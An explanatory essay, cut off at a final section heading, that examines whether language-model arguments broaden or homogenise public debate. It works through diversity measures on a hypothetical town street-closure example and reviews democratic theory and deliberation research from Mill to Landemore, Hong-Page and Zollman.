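# Can AI-Generated Arguments Broaden Public Debate Without Homogenising It?

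## What does it mean to broaden a debate, or to homogenise it?

Public debate is the exchange of arguments through which members of a society form opinions on questions they have to settle together. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now supply some of those arguments. People ask chatbots about politics, draft opinion pieces with them and sometimes read posts that a chatbot wrote.

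Two recent findings about how AI affects the range of arguments in a debate seem to conflict. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put a chatbot into ten-minute group discussions, where it supplied arguments that nobody had yet raised. On average, the participants then mentioned more arguments than people in discussions without the chatbot. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave five language models the questions from earlier debates in the *New York Times* and the *Boston Review*. The models' essays mostly repeated one another's main arguments, while the human writers mostly made arguments that nobody else in the debate had made.

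Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Broadening a debate means increasing the number of distinct arguments in it. Homogenising it means reducing how much arguments vary between people or texts, which can happen even while each person meets more arguments than before. The results depend largely on whose arguments a researcher counts and what the researcher treats as a single argument.

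### Arguments, viewpoints and perspectives

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. "Close it" is a viewpoint, meaning a position on the issue. "Close it, because the fumes make children ill" is an argument, meaning a claim about what people should do or believe, together with a reason for it. Two residents can share the viewpoint but give different arguments for it.

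*Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions* (Draws, Inel and colleagues, 2022) turns this difference into a labelling scheme for texts such as tweets. One label gives the stance, on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The other gives the "logic of evaluation", the kind of good the text appeals to. "Women should be treated fairly" and "empowering women would benefit the economy" both support feminism, the first on moral grounds and the second on economic ones. The scheme has seven logics: inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional and ecological. People on either side of a debate can use any of them. For example, someone could support closing the street on economic grounds because visitors on foot would spend more, or oppose it on economic grounds because drivers would shop elsewhere.

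A debate can include both sides and still offer few interpretations of the issue. Baden and Springer (2017), in *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, reviewed how communication researchers measure the diversity of views in the news and found that most studies look at which sources journalists cite. But many sources can repeat the same few interpretations. Measures of political sides have a similar weakness, because they can't distinguish between different interpretations that support the same policy.

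The political theorist Iris Marion Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, ties perspective to social position, because people in different positions know and notice different things. She gives the example of people with disabilities, who can point out biases in the built environment that others have never had reason to see. A perspective does not settle a viewpoint, and Young writes that members of one social group usually disagree widely about politics. In the town, a hospital porter whose late shift ends after the last bus will know something about the street that most residents do not, whichever way the porter votes. Perspectives matter to the range of arguments because some arguments are unlikely to occur to people who lack them.

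Counting the arguments in a debate requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Vuk and colleagues matched what people wrote against a fixed list. Kim and colleagues had a language model label each pair of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and treated a pair in either of the first two classes as a repeat. Two of the researchers checked this scheme by labelling 100 pairs by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.61 with all four labels and 0.80 when they only had to separate repeats from non-repeats. How finely arguments are sorted can determine the result. Sorting by the seven logics of Draws and colleagues limits any debate to seven kinds of reason, while sorting by exact wording makes nearly every sentence count as new.

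### How a language model's arguments reach a debate

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a passage of text. It selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers from people or other programs. Because the selection usually involves some chance, the same question can produce differently worded answers. But everyone who asks the same model that question in the same way draws on the same set of probabilities, whereas people who each ask a different neighbour draw on different memories.

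The arguments then enter public debate by several routes:

- As a participant, the model posts in a discussion under its own name, as the chatbot of Vuk and colleagues did. In some of their groups it carried the title of moderator.
- As a writing aid, it drafts or rewrites what a person will publish. Kim and colleagues mention opinion essays and policy memos.
- As an adviser, it answers one person's questions in private. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, include in this shift the AI overviews that search engines now place before their results.
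- As a mediator, it helps people who disagree to find common ground.
- As a summariser, it condenses what many people have said into a text that others read in place of the originals.

The model can use each of these routes to deliver arguments that people supplied or arguments that it composed itself. The chatbot built by Vuk and colleagues delivered arguments that people had supplied. The researchers had asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe about the use of AI in healthcare, and two of the researchers had sorted the answers into a list of distinct arguments. During a discussion, the model identified which arguments on the list had not come up. The program then picked one of these at random and posted it with a short explanation that the researchers had written in advance. An ordinary chatbot asked for arguments about healthcare, by contrast, composes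 the arguments itself.

### One person, one group, the whole public

The range of arguments has a different size at each level at which one counts it.

A count of one person's arguments may cover those they hear, those they could give if asked, or those they actually state. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir count those a person could give. A person's "argument repertoire" is the relevant reasons they can offer for their own opinion, plus the relevant reasons they think people of the opposite opinion might have. Someone can therefore score highly without stating any of these reasons in public. *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion* applied the measure to a survey of 1,684 Americans in early 2000, using open-ended questions.

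A group's count is the number of distinct arguments its members raise in the discussion. Vuk and colleagues reported a count for each participant and for each group of four or five people. A group's count is smaller than the sum of its members' counts whenever two members make the same argument.

The third level is the whole public, which includes all the groups, letters, posts and articles on a question. It does not necessarily change in the same way as the other two. If a chatbot introduced the same three arguments into a thousand separate discussions, each discussion might gain three arguments, but the public as a whole would gain at most three, and none if people had already made all three elsewhere.

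Ecologists met the same problem long ago, because each plot in a forest can be rich in species even when every plot contains the same ones. In *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, Tuomisto (2017) calls the average diversity of a single plot "alpha" and the total for the forest "gamma". She notes that the arithmetic works for any collection of things that people have classified into types, which includes arguments.

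### Adding and replacing

Four residents of the town discuss the street. Together they make nine arguments, numbered 1 to 9 in the table below. Argument 1 is that the fumes harm children, argument 5 is that shops would lose customers who drive, and argument 9 is that the porter cannot get home without a car. Each resident then consults a chatbot, which gives all four the same three arguments: 1, 5 and a new argument 10, that house prices near the street would rise.

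In one version of the story, the residents keep making all their own arguments and add the chatbot's three. In the other, they make the chatbot's three arguments and keep only one of their own.

| | At the start | Adding | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Shopkeeper | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 5, 10 |
| Builder | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 1, 5, 6, 10 |
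| Porter | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 5, 8, 10 |
| Arguments per person | 3 | 5 or 6 | 4 |
| Distinct arguments in public | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Effective number of arguments | 8.5 | 8.3 | 5.7 |

The new public range is the old one, plus any arguments the chatbot introduces that nobody had made, minus any that everybody stops making. Adding gives 9 + 1 − 0 = 10 arguments. Replacing gives 9 + 1 − 3 = 7, because arguments 3, 7 and 9 disappear. Two residents had made each of arguments 3 and 7, but both dropped them. Only the porter had made argument 9, about getting home, and now nobody makes it.

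The two versions look much alike to any one resident. In both, all four state more arguments than before and could honestly report that the chatbot had widened their thinking. Someone would have to compare the four lists to see the loss, so a study that measures each person separately cannot show what happened to the public range.

Whether people add arguments or replace them probably depends partly on how much room they have. A chatbot's message in an online discussion does not displace the other messages. A letter to a newspaper has a length limit, so a writer who accepts a suggested paragraph may have to cut one of their own. People may also read the chatbot's arguments and repeat none of them, in which case the range of arguments each person has heard grows but the public range stays at 9.

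Much of the trouble comes from the chatbot giving everyone the same arguments. The shared set took nine additions, counting each resident separately, and raised the public range by one. If the chatbot had given each resident one new argument, different from the others', and they had all kept their own, four additions would have raised the range from 9 to 13.

Adding does still make the residents more alike. The ecologist Lou Jost (2019), in *What do we mean by diversity?*, describes a test that divides the diversity of the pool by the average diversity of its parts. Four people would score between 1, if they all made the same arguments, and 4, if they shared none. The residents start at 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Adding lowers their score to 1.9, and replacing lowers it to 1.75. The two scores are close, even though the public loses nothing with adding. A finding that people have become more similar therefore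 does not by itself show that the debate as a whole has narrowed.

### Coverage and validity

When researchers want to know how well a model's arguments match those that people make, they can compare the two sets directly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing human disagreement in AI systems, give a pair of ratios. They write them for viewpoints, but the ratios work equally well for arguments:

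*coverage = arguments that both the people and the model make ÷ all arguments that the people make*

*validity = arguments that both the people and the model make ÷ all arguments that the model makes*

The chatbot gave arguments 1, 5 and 10. The residents had made nine arguments, including 1 and 5 but not 10. The chatbot's coverage is therefore 22 per cent, because it gave two of the residents' nine arguments, and its validity is 67 per cent, because the residents had made two of its three.

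Neither coverage nor validity is enough on its own. A model that listed all nine of the residents' arguments along with 91 that no resident would make would have perfect coverage but only 9 per cent validity. If it offered only argument 1, its validity would be perfect, but it would miss the other eight. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers must first remove paraphrases, because otherwise one argument in three wordings counts as three.

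Both ratios also depend on which people the chatbot is compared with. If a fifth resident, an estate agent, joins the discussion with arguments 10, 11 and 12, the chatbot's validity rises to 100 per cent and its coverage to 3/12, or 25 per cent, even though its own arguments haven't changed. Low validity may mean that a model has produced arguments no sensible person would make, but it may equally mean that the researchers asked too few people. Coverage and validity figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which human group was used for comparison.

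Neither ratio reflects how common an argument is. Missing an argument that half the town makes lowers coverage exactly as much as missing one that only the porter makes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish covering the range of human views from reproducing how often people hold each one, and treat them as aims that need separate tests.

### The unique rate

Kim and colleagues needed a measure of repetition within a set of texts, and used the share of arguments that no other contribution to the same debate substantially repeats:

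*unique rate = arguments with no match elsewhere in the set ÷ all arguments in the set*

The raw rate is the share of statements with no match, counting every statement of an argument separately. At the start, the residents make twelve statements, and six of them (arguments 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9) have no match, so the rate is 50 per cent. It falls to 5 of 21, or 24 per cent, after adding, and to 4 of 16, or 25 per cent, after replacing. The raw rate is therefore almost the same for a public that kept all its arguments as for one that lost three.

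Part of the reason is the size of the sets. The more statements a set contains, the more likely each one is to have a match, and in a set of one the unique rate is always 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore compare groups at equal size by calculating the expected unique rate in a random sample of a fixed number of arguments from each group. In samples of twelve, the residents' rate is 50 per cent at the start, 37 per cent after adding and 26 per cent after replacing. The correction makes the difference between adding and replacing clearer. The rate still falls in both cases because it measures how far people repeat one another, and repetition can rise without any argument dropping out.

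### The effective number of arguments

A plain count of distinct arguments gives rare ones too much weight, because it counts an argument that one person mentioned once the same as an argument that everybody repeats. Jost gives the example of a community of ten butterfly species, one abundant and nine vanishingly rare. In many ways, it is more like a community with a single species than one with ten equally common species.

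The effective number of arguments, which ecologists know as Hill-Shannon diversity, takes this into account. It is the number of equally common arguments that would be as varied as the uneven mixture actually present. Wright and colleagues apply it to the claims in language models' answers. The formula is

*effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)*

where *p* is one argument's share of all the statements made. To work it out, multiply each argument's share by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign. This gives the Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain one would be about which argument a randomly chosen statement contains. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy turns it back into a number of arguments. At the start, three of the residents' arguments each have a share of 2/12 and six have a share of 1/12. The entropy comes to 2.14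 and the effective number to 8.5, a little under the actual nine because the shares are slightly uneven.

The last step matters because entropy is hard to interpret directly. In Jost's example, two communities have entropies of 2.77 and 3.46. These convert to 16 and 32 equally common species, so the second community is twice as diverse as the first, although its entropy is only about 25% higher.

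Any such measure involves a decision about how much weight to give to what is rare. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree, writing in the ecology journal *Oikos*, argue that a researcher cannot avoid that decision and has to make it. The plain count gives rare arguments the greatest weight. The effective number weights each argument by its share. A third measure, 1 ÷ Σ p², leans towards the common ones. For the residents the three behave as follows:

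| | At the start | Adding | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Effective number | 8.5 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Measure favouring common arguments | 8.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Replacing narrows the debate by every measure. Adding can raise the range, barely change it or lower it, depending on how much weight the measure gives to rare arguments. Under Jost's rule, one community is unambiguously more diverse than another only if it is more diverse at every weighting. The residents' debate is therefore clearly narrower after replacing, but neither clearly broader nor clearly narrower after adding.

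Repeating one argument many times can lower the effective number of arguments even when every argument survives. Suppose the residents keep to their original twelve statements and an automated account adds 88 posts of argument 10. The town now has ten arguments instead of nine, but the effective number is 1.9. Jost describes the same effect in nature, where the arrival of one superabundant species makes abundance-sensitive measures fall dramatically. A passer-by who reads one post at random will read argument 10 about nine times in ten, though the other arguments are all still there. Distinguishing this kind of fall from one in which arguments disappear requires the absolute numbers as well as the shares.

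Sample size affects this measure too. Wright and colleagues point out that an equal number of statements from each source can make a varied source look less varied than it is, since its rare claims take longer to turn up. They cut their samples down until each one captures about the same proportion of what its source would produce. (They call that proportion "coverage", in the ecologists' sense of the word, which has nothing to do with coverage of human arguments.)

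### What no count captures

All these measures treat any two distinct arguments as equally different. Jost notes that the standard formulas give five species of rat the same diversity as a rat, an armadillo, a manatee, a pangolin and a monkey. Likewise, they give five arguments about parking revenue the same diversity as one each on health, trade, safety, fairness and bus services.

These measures also don't show whether an argument is good. Kim and colleagues say that they measure diversity, and that distinctive arguments need not be better or more accurate. Someone has to judge relevance before the counting starts. Cappella and colleagues, for example, include only relevant reasons in a person's repertoire. Baden and Springer doubt that more interpretations are always better, since some rest on poor information and people can take in only so many.

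How much range a debate needs depends on what one wants it to do. Baden and Springer compare several models of democracy on this point. In one, it is enough to represent the views of the main political actors, usually elected ones, in proportion. In another, interpretations that challenge the mainstream are valuable in themselves. The residents' nine arguments might satisfy the first model but not the second.

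Finally, counting arguments does not show whether anybody believes them. Validity comes closest, but it establishes only that someone in the comparison group has made the argument, perhaps as a devil's advocate. Argument 10 raises the town's range from 9 to 10 even if no resident cares about house prices.

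## Why should hearing more arguments improve democratic decisions?

A town that has heard ten arguments may decide no better than one that has heard four, so the number alone does not explain why more would be better. Theorists have given two main reasons for hearing a wide range of arguments. Some think it leads to better decisions, while others think it makes decisions more legitimate, because a community owes reasons to the people who have to live with its decisions.

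### Mill on opposed opinions

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gives the classic defence in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which sets out four grounds for letting people contradict received opinion. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the received opinion lacks. Even when the received opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Eventually they may forget what it means and repeat it as a formula that has no effect on how they live.

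Mill's first two grounds concern the public as a whole. Someone has to put forward the missing truth, but not every citizen has to hear it straight away. His other two grounds concern each person separately. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," Mill writes. He thinks three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion in morals, religion or politics consists of answers to the case for its rivals, unlike in geometry, where the wrong side has no arguments. In the town, the parent who worries about fumes can't know whether that worry is a good enough reason to close the street until someone explains how closing it would hurt the porter.

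An argument can also be worth hearing when its conclusion is wrong. Mill thought eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation were nearer the truth than Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked it. But Rousseau had noticed that artificial society could demoralise people, which his opponents had missed.

Mill wrote mainly against censorship, but he went further than letting people speak and wanted them to look for arguments that nobody had offered. Where an important truth has no opponents left, he wants people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments they can, although he thinks objections have more force when they come from people who believe them. He regrets that the education of his time has no substitute for Socratic questioning or the disputations of medieval schools, which made students face objections even if they had never met anyone who raised them.

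Mill expected free discussion to help committed partisans less. He admits that it often makes them more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. Calmer bystanders benefit, so his case depends on how many of them a debate has, which he does not try to find out. He also did not think variety was always good. He expected the number of disputed questions to fall as knowledge improved, and he welcomed this where the surviving opinions were true, though he thought people would then understand them less vividly.

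### Reasons for the people who lose

Jürgen Habermas, Joshua Cohen, and Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson developed the argument from legitimacy in the late twentieth century. A vote shows which side is larger, but being outnumbered is a poor reason for the losers to accept the result. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Cohen judges an outcome's legitimacy by whether equals could reach free and reasoned agreement on it. Gutmann and Thompson ask citizens and officials to justify laws to one another with reasons that the others could accept. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on using AI to support deliberation, describe the common idea as mutual justification among free and equal citizens, as well as adding up their preferences.

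On this view, hearing more arguments can be valuable even if it doesn't lead to better decisions. If the town closes the street without anyone considering how the porter will get home, it has failed to justify the closure to the porter, even if closing the street is the right choice. Which arguments are missing therefore matters more than how many. A new argument about house prices adds little to the decision's legitimacy if no resident is concerned about them.

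Organised deliberation is hard to scale. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to study an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members. Public hearings are open to more people but favour those with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked what a citizens' assembly can offer everyone else. If its members change their minds after discussion, many outsiders will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), an American study of organised deliberation, considers several replies. One is to publicise the arguments that persuaded the members. Other people could then weigh those arguments too, but they still couldn't reply to the members.

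### Landemore's case for the many

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the argument from better decisions in its most ambitious modern form. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that the intelligence of a democratic decision depends more on the "cognitive diversity" of the people who take part than on how able each of them is. By cognitive diversity she means differences in how people see problems and predict what will happen. Her argument has five steps:

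1. Nobody can predict which problems a community will face over the coming years.
2. Nobody can therefore tell in advance which ways of thinking it will need.
3. Groups solve problems better when their members think in different ways, and this matters more than the ability of each member.
4. Including everyone on equal terms brings in the most ways of thinking.
5. Inclusive deliberation followed by a majority vote is therefore likely to produce better decisions than rule by a select few.

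Since a whole country can't meet in one room, Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues for choosing representatives at random.

The third step is the least obvious, since many people would expect a group of the ablest individuals to do best. Landemore supports the step mainly with a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), a critique of her book *Democratic Reason*, points out how heavily her argument rests on their work.

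### Problem-solvers who get stuck in different places

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a problem-solver as someone who improves a proposed solution until they get stuck, unable to see any further improvement. A group is stuck only when every member is stuck at the same solution, so people who get stuck at different solutions can help one another.

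*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small numerical example that can also be told as a story about the town. There are four possible plans for the street. Each resident either changes the plan under discussion to a better one or leaves it alone.

| Plan under discussion | Value | Porter's choice | Parent's choice | Builder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
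| A: leave the street open | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B: close it at weekends | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C: close it every day, except to buses | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D: the same as C, with a late bus | 1.00 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The porter is the best individual, averaging 0.75 across the four starting points. But the porter gets stuck at plan B, and ten identical porters would too. The parent points out that children breathe the fumes on school days, which moves the discussion from B to C, and the porter then suggests the late bus. Together they reach the best plan from every starting point.

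The builder alone scores the same as the parent but adds nothing to the porter's work, because the builder also gets stuck at B. Together, the parent and the builder average 0.81, better than the porter alone, though each is individually worse than the porter.

Hong and Page prove a general theorem about such groups. It depends on these assumptions:

- All the solvers value the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
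- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- A group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

They then draw solvers at random from a pool, and the same solver can be drawn more than once. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a separate, larger draw.

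Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each given a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the steps 1, 4 and 11 looked one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moved whenever the new place was better, and stopped when no step helped. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached solutions with an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

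### The dispute over the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticises both the theorem and the simulation. She shows that the theorem is false as Hong and Page first stated it. They required only that, for every imperfect solution, some solver would move to a different one. If two solutions have equal value, one solver can move from the first to the second and another can move back, without any improvement. The error is easy to fix by ruling out ties.

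Thompson's more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial, which she explains with a die. Suppose each face represents a different solver, and solver 1 is the best. A group picked by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will produce many more than fifty copies of solver 1, so the "best fifty" will all be solver 1. By assumption, fifty copies of a solver do no better than one. The theorem therefore shows only that all the solvers together do better than a single imperfect one. Hong and Page introduced their paper by asking whether an employer should hire the 20 applicants with the highest test scores or 20 at random from a pool of 1,000, and the theorem does not answer that question.

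Hong and Page had said in their paper that the identical copies were a side effect of simplifying the mathematics, and that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but not necessarily identical. But even people who think alike differ from algorithms. Thompson observes that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten humans would probably divide up the work.

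Romaniega agrees with Thompson that the theorem's assumptions contain its conclusion, and adds that in his four-solution example a group without the best solver cannot outperform that solver. This second claim is wrong by the average he uses, as the example of the parent and the builder shows. The theorem may be trivial, but the effect it describes can occur in small groups, even without copies or the best solver.

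Thompson and later critics also disagree about why the random groups did better in the simulation. Thompson reproduced the result but found that groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups, and concluded that randomness was responsible. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found a problem with the score. Under Hong and Page's definition, a solver with steps (5, 6, 9) and one with steps (9, 5, 6) are as different as two solvers can be, although they use the same three steps. When they built groups with as many different steps as possible among their members, those groups clearly beat the random ones. Groups seem to benefit from having many different steps available, which is closer to having many distinct arguments than to having many different people.

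In their replication, Grim and colleagues found that the random group won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But the result depended on the kind of problem. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so a solver who does well on one problem is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling such solvers lucky rather than expert. They then made the problems smoother, so that nearby solutions had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another. Beyond a fairly low level of smoothness, groups of the best individuals did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when the solvers could choose from a larger set of steps. In an earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, they also had group members search at the same time instead of in turn, and the most successful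 groups mixed experts with others.

Nobody knows how smooth political problems are, so these results can't establish whether a random assembly would make better decisions than a panel of experts. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not provide reliable evidence of when.

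Another, more basic difference from politics is that the residents in the table all recognise that plan C is better than plan B as soon as someone suggests it. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* calls this kind of premise an "oracle assumption" and argues that it leads Landemore's use of the theorem to underestimate the complexity of political problems. Real residents may disagree about whether C is an improvement, and may argue each other out of a good plan. Romaniega builds a rival model in which group members can block one another in this way, and a less diverse but more competent group wins. He uses this result to show that the choice of assumptions decides the outcome, not to make a claim about society.

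*DeliChess* (2026) studied group discussion of chess puzzles, where members could not simply look up how good a suggested move was. Participants tried each puzzle alone and then discussed it in a group. Groups improved more when their members' first answers had differed more in quality, with a correlation of 0.295 on one measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups whose members had merely suggested different moves did not improve significantly more. Groups sometimes adopted a good answer that only a minority had found, and sometimes abandoned the best answer they already had. These correlations do not establish that diversity caused the improvement, but they fit the idea that a new suggestion helps mainly when it is better than what the group has and the other members can tell that it is.

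Landemore writes that even if her argument fails to explain how actual democracies work, it can serve as a standard for diagnosing what is wrong with them. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the claim that the many are smarter than the few. The part of Hong and Page's work that best withstands criticism is the more modest claim that adding someone who thinks differently can help a group that is stuck, provided that the newcomer sees an improvement the others missed and they recognise it. An argument delivered without the person who thought of it may help in the same way once, but it won't supply that person's next idea.

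### Agreeing about a disagreement

Many political questions have no solution everyone would recognise as best. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer therefore propose a different aim for deliberation, which they call meta-consensus. People reach it when they agree on which considerations matter and how they bear on the choices, even if they still want different things. The parent and the shopkeeper might both accept that closing the street would reduce fumes and also reduce the shops' trade. They could still disagree about whether to close it, because one gives more weight to health and the other to trade.

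Niemeyer and other researchers have turned part of this idea into a measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, a study that applies the index to language models, explains how it works. Before and after a deliberation, participants rate a list of 20 to 40 considerations and rank a few policies. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely the ratings match and how closely the rankings match, using correlations that run from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The gap between those two numbers shows how far the pair's reasons are out of step with their choices. The index is

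*DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap across all pairs*

Suppose the parent and the shopkeeper have nearly opposite ratings of the considerations and nearly opposite rankings of the policies, with a correlation of −0.8 for each. Their gap is 0, so their score is a perfect 1, although they disagree about almost everything. Now suppose the parent and the builder rank the policies almost identically (0.8) but have nearly opposite ratings of the considerations (−0.8). Their gap is 1.6 and their score is −2.2. Their consensus may not last, because they seem to want the same plan for incompatible reasons.

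The parent and the shopkeeper get a perfect score on the index without agreeing on which considerations matter. The index therefore measures whether people share an understanding of how considerations lead to choices, which is only half of meta-consensus.

Researchers have validated the index on nineteen human deliberations about topics including climate policy, healthcare and bioethics. Flechtner reports that it reliably rises when a deliberation succeeds. Participants' answers also usually move closer together. In human assemblies, at least, some convergence is an ordinary result of people hearing one another.

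### What happens when people deliberate

The largest body of human evidence comes from Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question a panel, and then the organisers survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the whole public would think if it had the chance to consider the issue properly.

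*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a deliberation on climate and energy policy in the United States in 2021. A representative sample of 962 people deliberated by video in 104 groups, while a control sample of 661 only answered the questionnaires. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and led the groups through arguments for and against each proposal. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. Of the 27 questions that most divided Republicans from Democrats, 22 showed significant changes in participants' views compared with the control group.

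Most participants who changed their views moved towards supporting stronger action on climate change, and those who were most sceptical at the start moved furthest. On many questions, Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Participants also agreed more with four factual statements about climate change, and those whose beliefs and worries changed most tended to change their policy views most. One would expect this if reasons were driving the changes, but the researchers measured beliefs and policy views in the same surveys, so they can't establish which changed first.

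The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the forum as a whole changed minds, but weaker evidence that the range of arguments did. Unlike the controls, participants received briefings, heard from panels and spent hours talking politely to strangers, and any of these could have mattered. People can also change their minds without becoming better informed, though Enríquez and colleagues cite earlier forums in which participants gained factual knowledge of the issues.

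Price, Cappella and Nir studied disagreement more directly in *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion*, using the survey of Americans and the "argument repertoire" measure described earlier. People who met more disagreement in their political conversations could give more reasons, especially reasons why someone might hold the opposite view. This is close to what Mill hoped for. But because the finding comes from a survey rather than an experiment, part of the explanation may be that people who already understand their opponents are more willing to talk to them.

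### When more exposure does harm

Hearing opposing views may make people less likely to take part in politics. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz found that Americans who discussed politics with people they disagreed with were more tolerant and more aware of the reasons for opposing views, but less likely to participate. Her explanation is that hearing good arguments on both sides can leave people ambivalent, and that taking a public stand can cause trouble with friends or colleagues who disagree.

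This trade-off may not apply to every kind of disagreement. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* cites research by John Gastil and colleagues, who found that serving on a jury that reached a verdict made people more likely to vote later. Jurors have to listen to both sides, but unlike relatives arguing at dinner, they are usually strangers with no friendships to protect, and they must reach a decision. Mutz's evidence, like that of Price and colleagues, also comes largely from surveys of people who have partly chosen whom they talk to.

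A second concern is that some arguments may never develop if everyone is always in the same discussion. In her 1990 essay *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that members of subordinate groups have repeatedly needed publics of their own, which she calls "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example is the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops, conferences and meeting places. There women developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that the wider public had no good way to discuss, and then took the terms into general debate. Jane Mansbridge similarly argues that disadvantaged groups need protected spaces to work out their ideas among themselves, and that their members should move back and forth between these spaces and the wider public.

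For the same reason, a single open meeting in the town might produce fewer arguments than several separate meetings followed by a joint one. At the open meeting, the porter may be the only night worker and may see the journey home as a private problem. A group of night workers could discover that they share the problem and turn it into an argument about whom the town's transport serves. But like-minded groups tend to become more extreme after discussion, and Fraser's and Mansbridge's proposals avoid the worst of this only if the groups eventually bring their arguments to everyone else.

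In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related effect in models of scientific communities. In a typical version, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that currently looks more promising, shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs. Communities in which everyone sees everyone else's results agree faster but settle on the worse method more often than communities with fewer connections.

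A group can reach the wrong conclusion when misleading results spread too quickly. Suppose an old treatment works for half of all patients and a new one works for 60 per cent. If a doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 17 per cent chance that it will help four or fewer, which makes it look worse than the old one. If every doctor hears about this at once, they may all give up on the new treatment, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. If the news spreads slowly, some doctors keep using the new treatment long enough to discover that it is better.

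Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor narrowed this result in 2017, reporting that fewer connections help mainly when the problem is hard, for example when there are few scientists, their samples are small and the two methods are almost equally good. In other cases, sharing everything does little harm and saves time. The scientists in Zollman's model share test results, whereas people in a public debate share arguments, which others can examine without running a new trial. Public debate is most like the model when an argument needs work before anyone can judge it. If the porter mentions the last bus and a confident neighbour replies that hardly anyone uses it, the meeting may drop the subject before anyone has counted the passengers.

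## How do self-selection and platform design narrow the arguments people meet?

An argument can fail to reach the public even when somebody has thought of it. That person may never post it online, other people may choose not to read the post, or a social media platform may rank it so low that nobody sees it. Researchers have measured each of these problems, but mostly by counting people and sources. They know a good deal about who comments and which political side a post comes from, but much less about the reasons it gives.

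### Who speaks

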